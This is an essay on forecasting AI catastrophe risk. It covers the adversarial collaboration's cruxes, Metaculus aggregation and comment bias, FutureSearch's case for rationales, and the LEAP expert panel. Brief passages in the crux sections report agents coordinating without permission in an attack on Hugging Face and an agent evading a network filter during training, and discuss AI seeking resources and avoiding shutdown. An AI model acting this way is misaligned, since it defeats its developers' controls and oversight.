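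| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.10% | 2% | 0.10% | 23.8% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0.20% | 40% | 0.12% | 18.9% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 25% | 0.10% | 25% | 0.10% | 25% |

For the short-term questions, each group's most valuable crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. These people were superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers, who study how to give AI the goals that people intend, for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign that important evidence had appeared. That is sensible, but it leaves open what the evidence would be.

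The question about METR did the most to bring the two groups' forecasts closer. For example, a sceptic called Blake in the study put the probability of the catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds the three abilities, Blake's forecast rises to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If it doesn't, their forecasts fall to 0.196% and 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

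Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The study combined these by multiplying their odds and taking the square root, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

Learning the answer should therefore narrow the gap of nearly 23 points by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues report 1.2 points, apparently because they calculate a 5.35% reduction on a logarithmic measure of disagreement and apply it to the original gap. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain after the best short-term crux was resolved.

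Even that point depends on whose probabilities are right. Using Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because her two conditional forecasts average out to her original forecast. Using Blake's 15%, it shrinks to 20.9. The crux narrows the expected gap only because the calculation treats Yael as too confident that METR will find these abilities. Most of the expected agreement comes from the scenario in which METR doesn't find them by 2030 and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried.

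The answers to other questions would move the groups' forecasts further apart. For example, both groups expect that the named alignment researchers will not halve their estimates. If they don't, the concerned participants would become more worried, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their forecasts.

### Why the groups disagreed

The collaboration gives moderate evidence against two natural explanations for the XPT's result, that participants had not engaged enough and that the experts weren't good enough to make the case. Its participants spent far more time on AI than the XPT's did, and people worried about AI risk had recommended or approved the concerned experts. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, the lists matched well. Both groups, for instance, named the difficulty of killing everyone as an argument for low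 risk and the difficulty of alignment as an argument for high risk.

Still, people can list an argument without understanding it well. The researchers themselves compared the lists; a stricter test would have asked members of each group to distinguish their own side's summaries from the other side's imitations. The sceptics often listed the need to prepare for the worst, even if it is unlikely, as one of their opponents' best arguments. The concerned group rarely made this argument, which supports caution rather than a higher probability.

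Different expectations about the next few years explain little of the disagreement. When the researchers picked the best question for each individual, the median value was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. They did not ask what would happen if several cruxes resolved the same way, so several surprises together might matter more than these figures suggest.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in life satisfaction below 4 out of 10 in the median country (it was about 5.7 in 2020 to 2022). The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause at least one of these harms by 3023, and the concerned group gave 40%.

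| When the first severe harm happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because they are separate medians.) 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this result as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. It helps correct the idea that the sceptics thought AI harmless. Their 7.6% forecast for severe harm before 2100 is about 60 times their forecast for existential catastrophe. But I would not read too much agreement into 30% and 40%, since the concerned experts expect the harm within a lifetime and the sceptics mostly after 2100, and nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead.

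Both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would by then outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks. But they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics argued that the last few percent of tasks could take a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely. The question about displacement was also ambiguous. A reader commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it covered people who defer to AI advisers that really represent their interests.

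Rosenberg and colleagues saw differences in worldview behind these forecasts that go beyond AI. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave those arguments more weight and took as its starting point the many species that died out after humans arrived. A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that sceptics calculate the risk by listing what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants list what must go right for it to survive.

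A forecaster's estimate can depend heavily on whether they list the steps needed for extinction or the safeguards needed for survival. Someone who thinks extinction needs five steps, each with a 25% chance given the earlier ones, gets a risk of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Someone who thinks survival needs three safeguards, each with a 90% chance of holding, gets a 73% chance of survival (0.9³) and a 27% risk. None of these individual probabilities seems extreme, yet the results are close to the two groups' initial medians of 0.10% and 25%. The two estimates can't both be right, and a forecaster who tried both methods would at least discover the inconsistency.

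The evidence for the worldview explanation is weaker than the evidence against the others. It comes mainly from the researchers' interpretation of what participants wrote, and "worldview" can easily become a label for any disagreement the other explanations don't account for. A better test, which Rosenberg and colleagues suggest as future work, would be whether the same people divide the same way over an unrelated subject.

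### Asking experts for branching indicators

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a companion project to find better cruxes by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, one at a time. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that would change it substantially. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, though this could be conditional on an earlier event, as in the question trees that Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022.

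The researchers turned the interview answers into 75 forecasting questions and asked eight superforecasters to rate them on the same value of information measure. They compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025).

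The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It captured 6.3% of the maximum value on average, while the best question from a forecasting platform captured 0.28%. The second most informative, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away many people's basic powers by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. Questions about revenue from deep learning, attempts to shut down a power-seeking AI, and pathogens capable of causing extinction were also informative.

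Beating the platform questions is a modest achievement, since people choose those for their interest rather than their bearing on extinction. The raters were also few and mostly sceptical. Still, as in the adversarial collaboration, superforecasters valued questions about concrete harms, while experts were more interested in whether anyone had solved alignment. The method is also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions.

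### What a crux adds to a written reason

Free-text rationales show what forecasters thought worth mentioning, while cruxes quantify how much a consideration matters to the forecast. For example, economic growth from AI is a common topic in debates about AI risk, but more than half of the participants in each group considered 4% US growth irrelevant to their forecasts.

Cruxes also reveal disagreements among people who seem to be on the same side. The study asked about a year of 15% growth in the world economy by 2070. If that happened, the forecast of catastrophe from Vincent, a concerned participant, would rise from about 30% to 60%, because the growth would show that AI was powerful. Stella, also concerned, would drop from about 10% to 1%, because growth under human control would show that people could manage powerful AI. Their original forecasts alone did not show that they would react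 in opposite directions.

The written explanation is still necessary because Stella's 1% looks like a mistake without it. Some reasons also cannot be turned into useful questions. Both groups discussed instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and try to avoid shutdown. But a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it had no value to the median member of either group. One participant explained that such demonstrations would not be very hard to produce.

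People also don't necessarily change their minds in the way they predict. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to have little effect, but several lowered their forecasts when policymakers began to pay attention. Forecasts also depended on how long participants spent on a question. Asked to assume that AI had caused two escalating disasters, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% when given ten minutes and at 17% when given an hour.

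Most of the ranking of cruxes is unreliable because each group had only eleven people. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of eleven from their own participants, only a few of the top questions stayed near the top. For the sceptics, the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly noise. Resampling can't correct for selection bias. The organisers chose participants who disagreed strongly and could argue well, so the study can't show how common either view is among superforecasters or AI experts. Because nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were domain experts, it also can't separate the effects of forecasting skill, professional training and prior opinion.

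### Cruxes that events may have settled

Nearly all the cruxes run until 2030, so it is too early to resolve them as "no". The question about METR still appears to be open. METR describes agents coordinating without permission in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but the crux requires a finding that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment.

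Another question was whether AI would solve one of several famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). If mathematicians accept it as a solution to the prize problem, this crux would probably resolve as "yes". The sceptics had given that outcome a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, but neither group's median forecast of catastrophe would change much.

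The question with the strongest case for a "yes" is whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it sought power. The study's definition of seeking power includes autonomous hacking and getting around developers' restrictions. The sceptics gave the event a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. OpenAI moved to contain its agents after the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, it stopped a training run in which an agent had evaded a network filter. It is debatable whether these actions count as disabling the system. If they do, the median conditional forecast of catastrophe is 0.2% for the sceptics and 30% for the concerned group, which is a wider gap than when the study ended.

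## Comments and missing reasons on Metaculus

The sceptics and concerned experts in the 2023 study wrote out their reasons because the organisers asked them to. According to the Metaculus FAQ, forecasters on the site predict by moving a slider to a probability, and adding a comment is optional. The site asks commenters to do more than state an opinion, unless the opinion is a numerical forecast. Someone who copied the crowd's number has little to post, so copying could be a common reason for a forecast and still rarely appear in the comments.

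Three questions give an idea of how many people comment on AI. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the same population threshold as the XPT's extinction question. The *Ragnarök Question Series* (Metaculus, 2019) covers whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is about the weak form of AGI.

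| Question | Date of figures | Crowd's forecast | Forecasters | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reduces humanity below 5,000 before 2100 | 29 October 2025 | 2% | 76 | 9 |
| An AI catastrophe, if it occurs, kills 95% or more | 18 September 2025 | 30% | 309 | 21 |
| First weakly general AI | 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | about 1,700 | 565 |

If every comment came from a different forecaster, 12% of forecasters would have commented on the first question, 7% on the second and one third on the last. The real shares are probably lower, because some people post several times and others comment without forecasting.

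### How the crowd's number can change without explanation

The published figure, called the Community Prediction, counts forecasts whether or not anyone gave a reason for them. Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, leaves out bots by default, and numbers the forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest. It then calculates a weighted median, in which forecast number n has this weight:

weight ∝ e^√n

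This favours recent forecasts heavily. With 309 forecasts standing, the newest 23 or so carry half the weight.

The figure can therefore move a long way without anyone changing their mind. On the question about a catastrophe killing 95% of humanity, Metaculus showed 57% from 230 forecasters on 24 December 2024. By 11 August 2025 it showed 22%, and by 18 September 30%, from 309 forecasters. If the 79 newcomers had also made the 79 latest forecasts, they would have held about 92% of the weight in September. A reader could easily mistake a change in who had forecast recently for a change in views about AI, and the 21 comments posted since 2019 are unlikely to show which caused the fall.

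Metaculus automatically withdraws old forecasts, using a feature it updated in June 2025, but this does little to remove them from questions about the distant future. By default, a forecast expires after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. The question about weakly general AI opened in 2020 and closes in 2200, so a forecast on it can stand for 18 years without being renewed. Forecasters don't have to give a reason when they renew a forecast either.

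### What forecasters argue about

Some commenters argue about the wording of the question. A trader on the prediction market Manifold, commenting under *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, bet on "no" because the Metaculus definition requires a single unified system and a test on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. When that market opened, the Metaculus crowd expected weakly general AI by 18 October 2025.

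On 31 August 2025 the Metaculus median was 19 April 2027, with the middle half of the probability between January 2026 and June 2030. By late July 2026 the median had moved 16 months later, to 23 August 2028, even though AI systems had improved quickly in the meantime. The trader's comment suggests a possible explanation: a company with a very capable AI system has little reason to check whether the same system can also learn an old Atari game. Forecasters may therefore be predicting when somebody will bother to run the tests, which would make the date a weaker measure of AI progress than it appears.

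Metaculus lets users add "key factors", short statements of what might affect a forecast, and vote on how strong each one is. In October 2025 Anthony's question had five. The one with the most votes (27) was a Chinese war over Taiwan, which was labelled as bringing weakly general AI earlier. Another, with 22 votes, was an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, which is apparently a joke. The other three were serious points about technology and supply: reliable AI agents that can carry out more than 50 steps, long-term contracts for computing power, and delays caused by power grids and export controls. They had one vote between them, and all three were labelled "later", though better agents and more computing power would presumably bring the date forward. Teams in the XPT sometimes made the same kind of mistake.

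Forecasters also defer to one another. exmateriae, a professional forecaster for Metaculus, recalled a question about when Anthropic's model Claude would finish a Pokémon game. exmateriae had been posting regular progress reports and impressions, and thought these were part of the reason the crowd clearly overestimated Claude's speed. This is one person's memory of one question, but it illustrates how a single commenter can influence many forecasts. A researcher who treated those forecasts as independent evidence would count the same impression many times.

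### Why commenters are not a sample of forecasters

People who comment may differ from those who don't. Someone with a strong view has more reason to write, as does someone who has found a fault in the question or enjoys arguing. Suppose 200 people forecast the probability of human extinction from AI, and 140 say 1% while 60 say 15%. The median forecast is 1%. If 5% of the first group and 20% of the second comment, the commenters are 7 people who said 1% and 12 who said 15%, so their median is 15%. Someone who read all 19 explanations would think that nearly two-thirds of the forecasters had said 15%, when only 30% had.

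More comments would not remove this bias. If there were 2,000 forecasters with the same commenting habits, 190 would comment and their median would still be 15%. The bias could be in the opposite direction if sceptics were the ones who liked to argue.

A researcher who knew how often each group comments could correct the count. In the example, each calm commenter would represent 20 forecasters and each worried commenter would represent five, which gives the original 140 and 60. Metaculus could calculate these rates because it stores everyone's forecasts. Anyone coding the comments by argument category would need these rates and would have to count people instead of comments. The method would still assume that calm forecasters who don't comment have the same reasons as those who do, which is doubtful if many of the silent ones copied the median.

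The same problem affects AI-written summaries of the comments, which christian (2023) announced for the site in *Metaculus Introduces AI-Powered Community Insights to Reveal Factors Driving User Forecasts*. OpenAI's GPT-4 received the recent predictions, the dated comments and the current Community Prediction, and summarised the arguments for different forecasts. Readers could flag a misleading summary. The summaries are convenient on a question with 565 comments. But christian said they would help readers understand what drives the Community Prediction, and comments from a small minority of forecasters can't show that. Given a fall from 57% to 30% and a few recent comments, a language model could easily write a plausible explanation based on those comments, even if the fall came from new forecasters joining. A reader who checked the summary against the comments wouldn't find the mistake.

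### Facts, reasons and models

In April 2024, Dan Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, published the most direct criticism of this situation, *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*. They argue that forecasters' reasons and models are often more valuable than their final probabilities, and that most of this value is lost. FutureSearch's product supplies forecasts with reasons, so the company has an interest in this conclusion. Schwarz used to host sessions in which leading forecasters worked through a question for an audience. Some told him they had prepared for the talk for longer than they would work on a typical tournament question with large prizes.

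The essay divides a rationale into facts, reasons and models. For facts, it recommends only that forecasters list the key ones and link them to primary sources. Good Judgment's 2024 analysis of the origins of COVID-19 fell short of this. It reported that 50 superforecasters had used base rates and scientific evidence, without specifying the base rates or the evidence.

Schwarz and colleagues want people who disagree to write up a shared view of the reasons, so that readers don't have to work through the whole debate. Their model is a 2019 contest run by Scott Alexander, in which pairs of opponents wrote joint essays on controversial subjects. By their count, four of the eight pairs reached a shared conclusion, including one that wrote about whether calorie restriction slows ageing. One of the pairs that failed to agree wrote about whether colonising space would reduce existential risk, a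 subject closer to the questions in the XPT.

A model, in their sense, contains numbers that a reader can replace to see how the conclusion changes. One of their examples comes from the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who used the history of other technologies to estimate a 30% chance that AI will go through a large, sudden jump in progress, at a rate of perhaps 2% a year if it does. Taking 2024 as the start, the chance of a jump by 2050 is:

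0.30 × (1 − 0.98²⁶) ≈ 12%

A reader who thinks 10% is more reasonable than 30% gets 4%. Two people who arrive at 12% and 4% can then see that they disagree about the first number, not the yearly rate. They could not have learned this from the final forecasts alone.

Schwarz and colleagues bet that the participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration would have agreed more if they had used models like this. There is little evidence for this. They searched the study's 150-page report for four such models and found only two references, both to a podcast appearance by one modeller. This shows that participants rarely cited the models, but not that the models would have changed their forecasts. The two groups disagreed mainly about what would follow from powerful AI, and each would still have had to enter its own estimate of that into a model. The essay itself quotes Molly Hickman of the Forecasting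 Research Institute warning that "Just because there's math doesn't make it right."

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed a draft of the essay, is more critical of Metaculus. He gives its AI forecasts little weight, mainly because the site encourages people to make very shallow forecasts on many questions. His informed guess is that probably fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters have done as much work as it would take to read Joe Carlsmith's long report on the risk from power-seeking AI. Lifland also objects that the site combines forecasts from anyone who opens an account. But giving more weight to better forecasters seems to make little difference, at least on questions that resolve soon. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for an older combined forecast that weighted users by skill, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary Community Prediction.

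The accuracy figures in the 2024 essay support Lifland's caution about AI in particular. Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.182 on AI questions, compared with 0.11 overall. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. AI questions may be harder, but readers still have less reason to trust a forecast on them that comes without a rationale.

### The replies

Lifland replied in the thread that what Schwarz and colleagues wanted was better described as in-depth research than as forecasting. Schwarz agreed that the boundary was unclear but thought forecasting should become more like research in every field.

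Another commenter defended forecasts without rationales, arguing that rationales take effort to write and that people use weather forecasts without knowing what went into them. The commenter added that bare numbers still reveal disagreements worth discussing and show when opinion has shifted. Schwarz thought that detecting shifts was probably the best of these arguments. It is a fair point, but a shift is hard to interpret without rationales. When the median date for weakly general AI moved by 16 months, nobody could tell from the number whether forecasters had become less impressed by AI or had reread the conditions.

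The same commenter suspected that officials sometimes ask for rationales because they don't trust the numbers, and that they might dismiss AI-generated rationales as hallucination. Schwarz accepted that distrust was part of the reason. In his experience, though, senior people often glance at a forecaster's record, nod, and then ask how they are supposed to use the forecast.

A FutureSearch employee argued that reasons help in combining forecasts. Suppose a president hears from several well-calibrated advisers, who each see about a 70% chance that a terrorist leader is in a certain place. If they all relied on the same source, 70% may be the best estimate. If three of them had independent evidence and would otherwise have said 50%, the odds multiply to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. The median is 70% in both cases. For AI extinction, the correction to the median could be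 large in either direction, because nobody knows how much of the crowd's 2% comes from separate lines of thought and how much from people reading the same few essays.

One person replied that they doubted the best rationales would ever be published, because people with a detailed idea of how to build AGI either fear it and don't want to speed it up, or want to build it first. Schwarz thought this had been more plausible three years earlier, before so many people without a stake in the race became interested in AGI. If it is still partly true, some of the best-informed people are missing from the comments on AI questions, however many others join in.

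### Paying for persuasive comments

Another person in the thread proposed an "update your forecast" button that would give prestige to commenters whose arguments change minds, and more prestige if the changes make forecasts more accurate. Metaculus has since adopted something close to the first part, a reward for changing minds. In August 2025 it introduced Comments of the Week and offered $5,000 in prizes for comments in a tournament on the future of AI. According to the Metaculus FAQ, the weekly ranking is based 40% on upvotes, 40% on votes from readers who say a comment changed their mind, and 20% on votes on the comment's key factors. Six comments win each week, and only votes from the first seven days count.

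These rewards should bring in more written reasons, but it is uncertain whether the reasons will be better. The ranking depends on readers' reactions, which in ACE did not predict which tips improved forecasts.

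## Rationales in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) are paid to take part and asked to give a written reason for every forecast, whereas comments are optional on Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute sends the panel a wave of five or six questions about once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the first three waves in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. For those waves, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public wrote 1.7 million words, probably the largest recent collection of reasons for forecasts about AI. Most of the questions are about how quickly AI will advance and how widely people will use it, so most of the reasons bear on catastrophe only indirectly.

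### Who wrote the reasons

The institute invited experts whom policymakers were likely to consult. The 339 who took part were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. They wrote about 460,000 words, while the public wrote about 1.1 million.

Expert rationales averaged 92 words, which implies about 5,000 of them. A quarter ran to more than 100 words and 8% to more than 200. Superforecasters wrote more, with 47% of their rationales over 100 words and 23% over 200. They also took longer, at a median of 90 minutes per survey compared with 44 for experts, although the institute paid them half as much ($83 a survey against $167). Forty-four minutes leaves an expert about eight minutes per question. In that time they had to read the background, often give forecasts for two or three different years, and explain themselves. (The clock stopped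 when someone left the page to look something up, so the true figure may be higher.)

Human and language-model judges score the rationales, and the best in each wave win prizes. The institute keeps the scoring criteria secret so that forecasters can't tailor their rationales to them. This is sensible, but outsiders can't check whether the judges reward length, as readers did in ACE.

Some kinds of expert were more willing to take part than others. Among first-wave respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism and 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 14% and 18% of the people the institute had set out to sample. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the forecasts, which barely changed the results. A summary of arguments is much harder to correct this way. If "many" experts mention AI improving itself, a reader can't tell how many of them had ties to effective altruism.

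### How the institute summarises them

For each question, the Forecasting Research Institute compares people who gave high forecasts with people who gave low ones. It describes each side's typical arguments under a few headings and illustrates them with quotations. Its *Wave 2* (2025) report, for example, has seven headings for one question about mathematics.

These analyses are informative about what people argued, but like Hadshar's summary of the XPT, they describe how common an argument was with words like "many", "several" and "a few", without counts or a measure of coder agreement. They also leave out who or what sorted the rationales and the cutoff between "low" and "high" forecasts. LEAP's data would support counts because each rationale belongs to one person and one forecast, whereas a team rationale in the XPT could mix the views of a dozen people.

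The institute has also used the panel's written responses to create new questions. In the first wave, it asked experts to describe the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in their own words. In the second, it listed those limitations and asked what share of the expert panel would call each one serious at the end of 2030, a forecast it can later check. The median expert predicted 55% for metacognition, roughly a system's knowledge of what it does and doesn't know, but only 20% for long-term memory.

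### Arguments for fast and slow progress

One question in the first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant, while in the rapid one it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer.

Experts who leaned towards rapid progress pointed to steady gains from larger models, more data and more computing power. One cited METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and concluded that systems would be doing weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. Many also expected AI to speed up its own development. Experts who leaned towards slow progress cited the cost of computing power and a shortage of good training data, and one expected energy to be the main bottleneck. Others thought even the moderate scenario would require a massive change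 in the underlying technology. Much of this repeats the XPT's arguments about timing, but energy is more prominent, presumably because AI companies were building very large data centres by 2025.

Forecasters gave more specific arguments about whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. High forecasters often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one. They also cited AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One mathematician replied that gifted teenagers can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a mathematician's whole career.

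Low forecasters used a base rate as well. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize was announced. If solutions keep arriving at that rate, the chance of at least one more in the 15 years to 2040 is:

1 − e^(−15/25) ≈ 45%

The base rate supports a low forecast only for someone who reads "substantially assist" strictly. Nearly every mathematician may be using AI by 2040, so a forecaster who counts any real help from it could start near 45% without expecting AI to become more creative. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, high forecasters tended to count any meaningful speeding up of the work, while low forecasters tended to be stricter. One low forecaster pointed out that the AI's contribution had to be something people probably couldn't have produced without it.

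Some of these reasons are weaker a year later. Several forecasters who gave low probabilities noted that AI could solve fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but later models have done much better. Progress in AI doesn't affect another of their reasons, which is that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Many of them thought this made a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible. Two forecasters could therefore both give 5% for 2030 with very different views of AI, one because of the waiting period and the other because they think AI lacks creativity.

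### When a low number means a lot of AI

Murphy and colleagues compare groups by treating a higher answer to most questions as a forecast of more AI progress. The rationales show that this sometimes misrepresents forecasters' views. Experts expected about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to be "AI-engaged" in 2030, up from 3% in 2022. A significant proportion of forecasters gave low numbers because the measure relies on abstracts. One forecaster, whose low answer would count as a prediction of less progress, expected scientists to use AI so routinely that they would not mention it, just as they don't mention using a computer.

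Similarly, a low forecast of AI's share of US electricity consumption could come from someone who expects AI companies to run out of money, someone who expects much more efficient chips, or someone who thinks electric cars will increase total consumption.

Two people can also give the same high number for opposite reasons. In the fourth wave, the median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from about $14 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that some panellists saw high valuations and rapid data centre construction as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without more staff. If the first group is right, the valuations are a reason to expect AI investment to fall.

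### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. This figure, the best-known LEAP result from 2025, was described as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, which is slightly different from what panellists were asked.

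One reader publicly raised two objections in November 2025. The first was that some statements of the result left out the words "best match", even though AI could fall well short of curing cancer and still be closer to the rapid scenario than to the other two. The second, more serious objection was that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one expert is sure that exactly 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" in 2030. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that every panellist chooses it, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both should answer 23%, but the first expert thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning a majority, while the second thinks it has a 23% chance.

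Someone who expects "rapid" to get an average of 23% of the votes can, without contradiction, put its chance of winning more than half the votes anywhere from 0% to 46%. (At 46%, it would get half the votes or barely more whenever it won, and none otherwise.) The survey's answers can't narrow this range.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The mistake was easy to make. In one footnote in the early text of the paper, Murphy and colleagues say the question asks "what percent of LEAP panelists" will choose each scenario, but in others they say it asks for a probability.

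The rationales that Murphy and colleagues quote don't settle how respondents understood the question. Nearly all of them discuss AI and don't mention the other panellists. One expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged", and another thought that the progress since ChatGPT's release did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. People who took the question to be about the scenarios themselves would be expected to write this way. But a person predicting a vote in 2030 would also have to begin with what AI will be like by then, and might see no need to explain how the panel would vote. The one possible exception is an expert who wrote of a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", which could be a remark about how the panel will vote or just a way of saying that the point is obvious.

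The institute could learn more by searching all the rationales on this question for mentions of panellists, votes or other experts. If few people mentioned them, most respondents probably gave their own probabilities for the scenarios, and the original report would have been closer to what they meant than to what the survey asked. Murphy and colleagues dropped another LEAP question, about AI in schools, because forecasters had understood it in opposing ways.

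A later question avoids the problem because its answer is a probability, although it still concerns a vote. In spring 2026 the institute asked for the probability that more than 50% of panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists.

Good Judgment, the company that supplies LEAP's superforecasters, has a different complaint about how the institute presents its results. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to the word "bullish" for superforecasters' views on when AI will beat their benchmark, and argues that the institute's blog post left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI, but the general advice to read the full report is sound.

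### From progress to catastrophe

In the ninth wave (May and June 2026), the institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, defined much as in the XPT, first assuming slow progress to 2030 and then rapid progress. The table gives the median expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
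|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert puts the risk this century five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, so arguments about energy, training data and self-improvement clearly matter to these forecasts. But in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the two groups' odds initially differed by a factor of about 330. A complete change of mind about the pace of AI would still leave most of a gap that large.

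These figures also show why the mistake over the scenario question matters. It is tempting to combine the two results. Leaving out the moderate scenario for simplicity, a 23% chance of rapid progress would give a risk by 2100 of:

0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% = 3.8%

The answer would be 2% if there were no chance of rapid progress and 5.7% if there were a 46% chance. We can't tell from the vote shares which figure is closer to what the experts believe.

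In their rationales, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into imposing protective rules.

Other answers from the same wave allow a rough check on this hope. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that, if so, it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, so the typical expert thinks a warning of this size will probably not come before 2031, although the rapid scenario has AI matching or surpassing the best humans by the end of 2030. The chance would presumably be higher if progress were rapid, and governments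 might react to something smaller. Still, a low forecast that relies on this argument needs a reason to expect the warning in time.

In the panel's rationales on regulation, forecasters used the same fact to support opposite forecasts. The institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Anthropic had recently chosen to withhold its Mythos model from the public. People who expected an early restriction took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. People who expected a late one argued that governments have less need to act when companies hold back voluntarily, and that they usually regulate how a product is used after its release. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Because both models were already out, the order didn't count as restricting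 an initial release, but it fits the second group's argument that governments usually regulate after release.

### The first repeated question

LEAP's main advantage over the XPT is that the same people keep answering. In April and May 2026 the institute repeated a question for the first time. The question, first asked in the summer of 2025, was how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale". Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panellists assigned a probability to each level, and the probability-weighted average is each person's expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who responded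 both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

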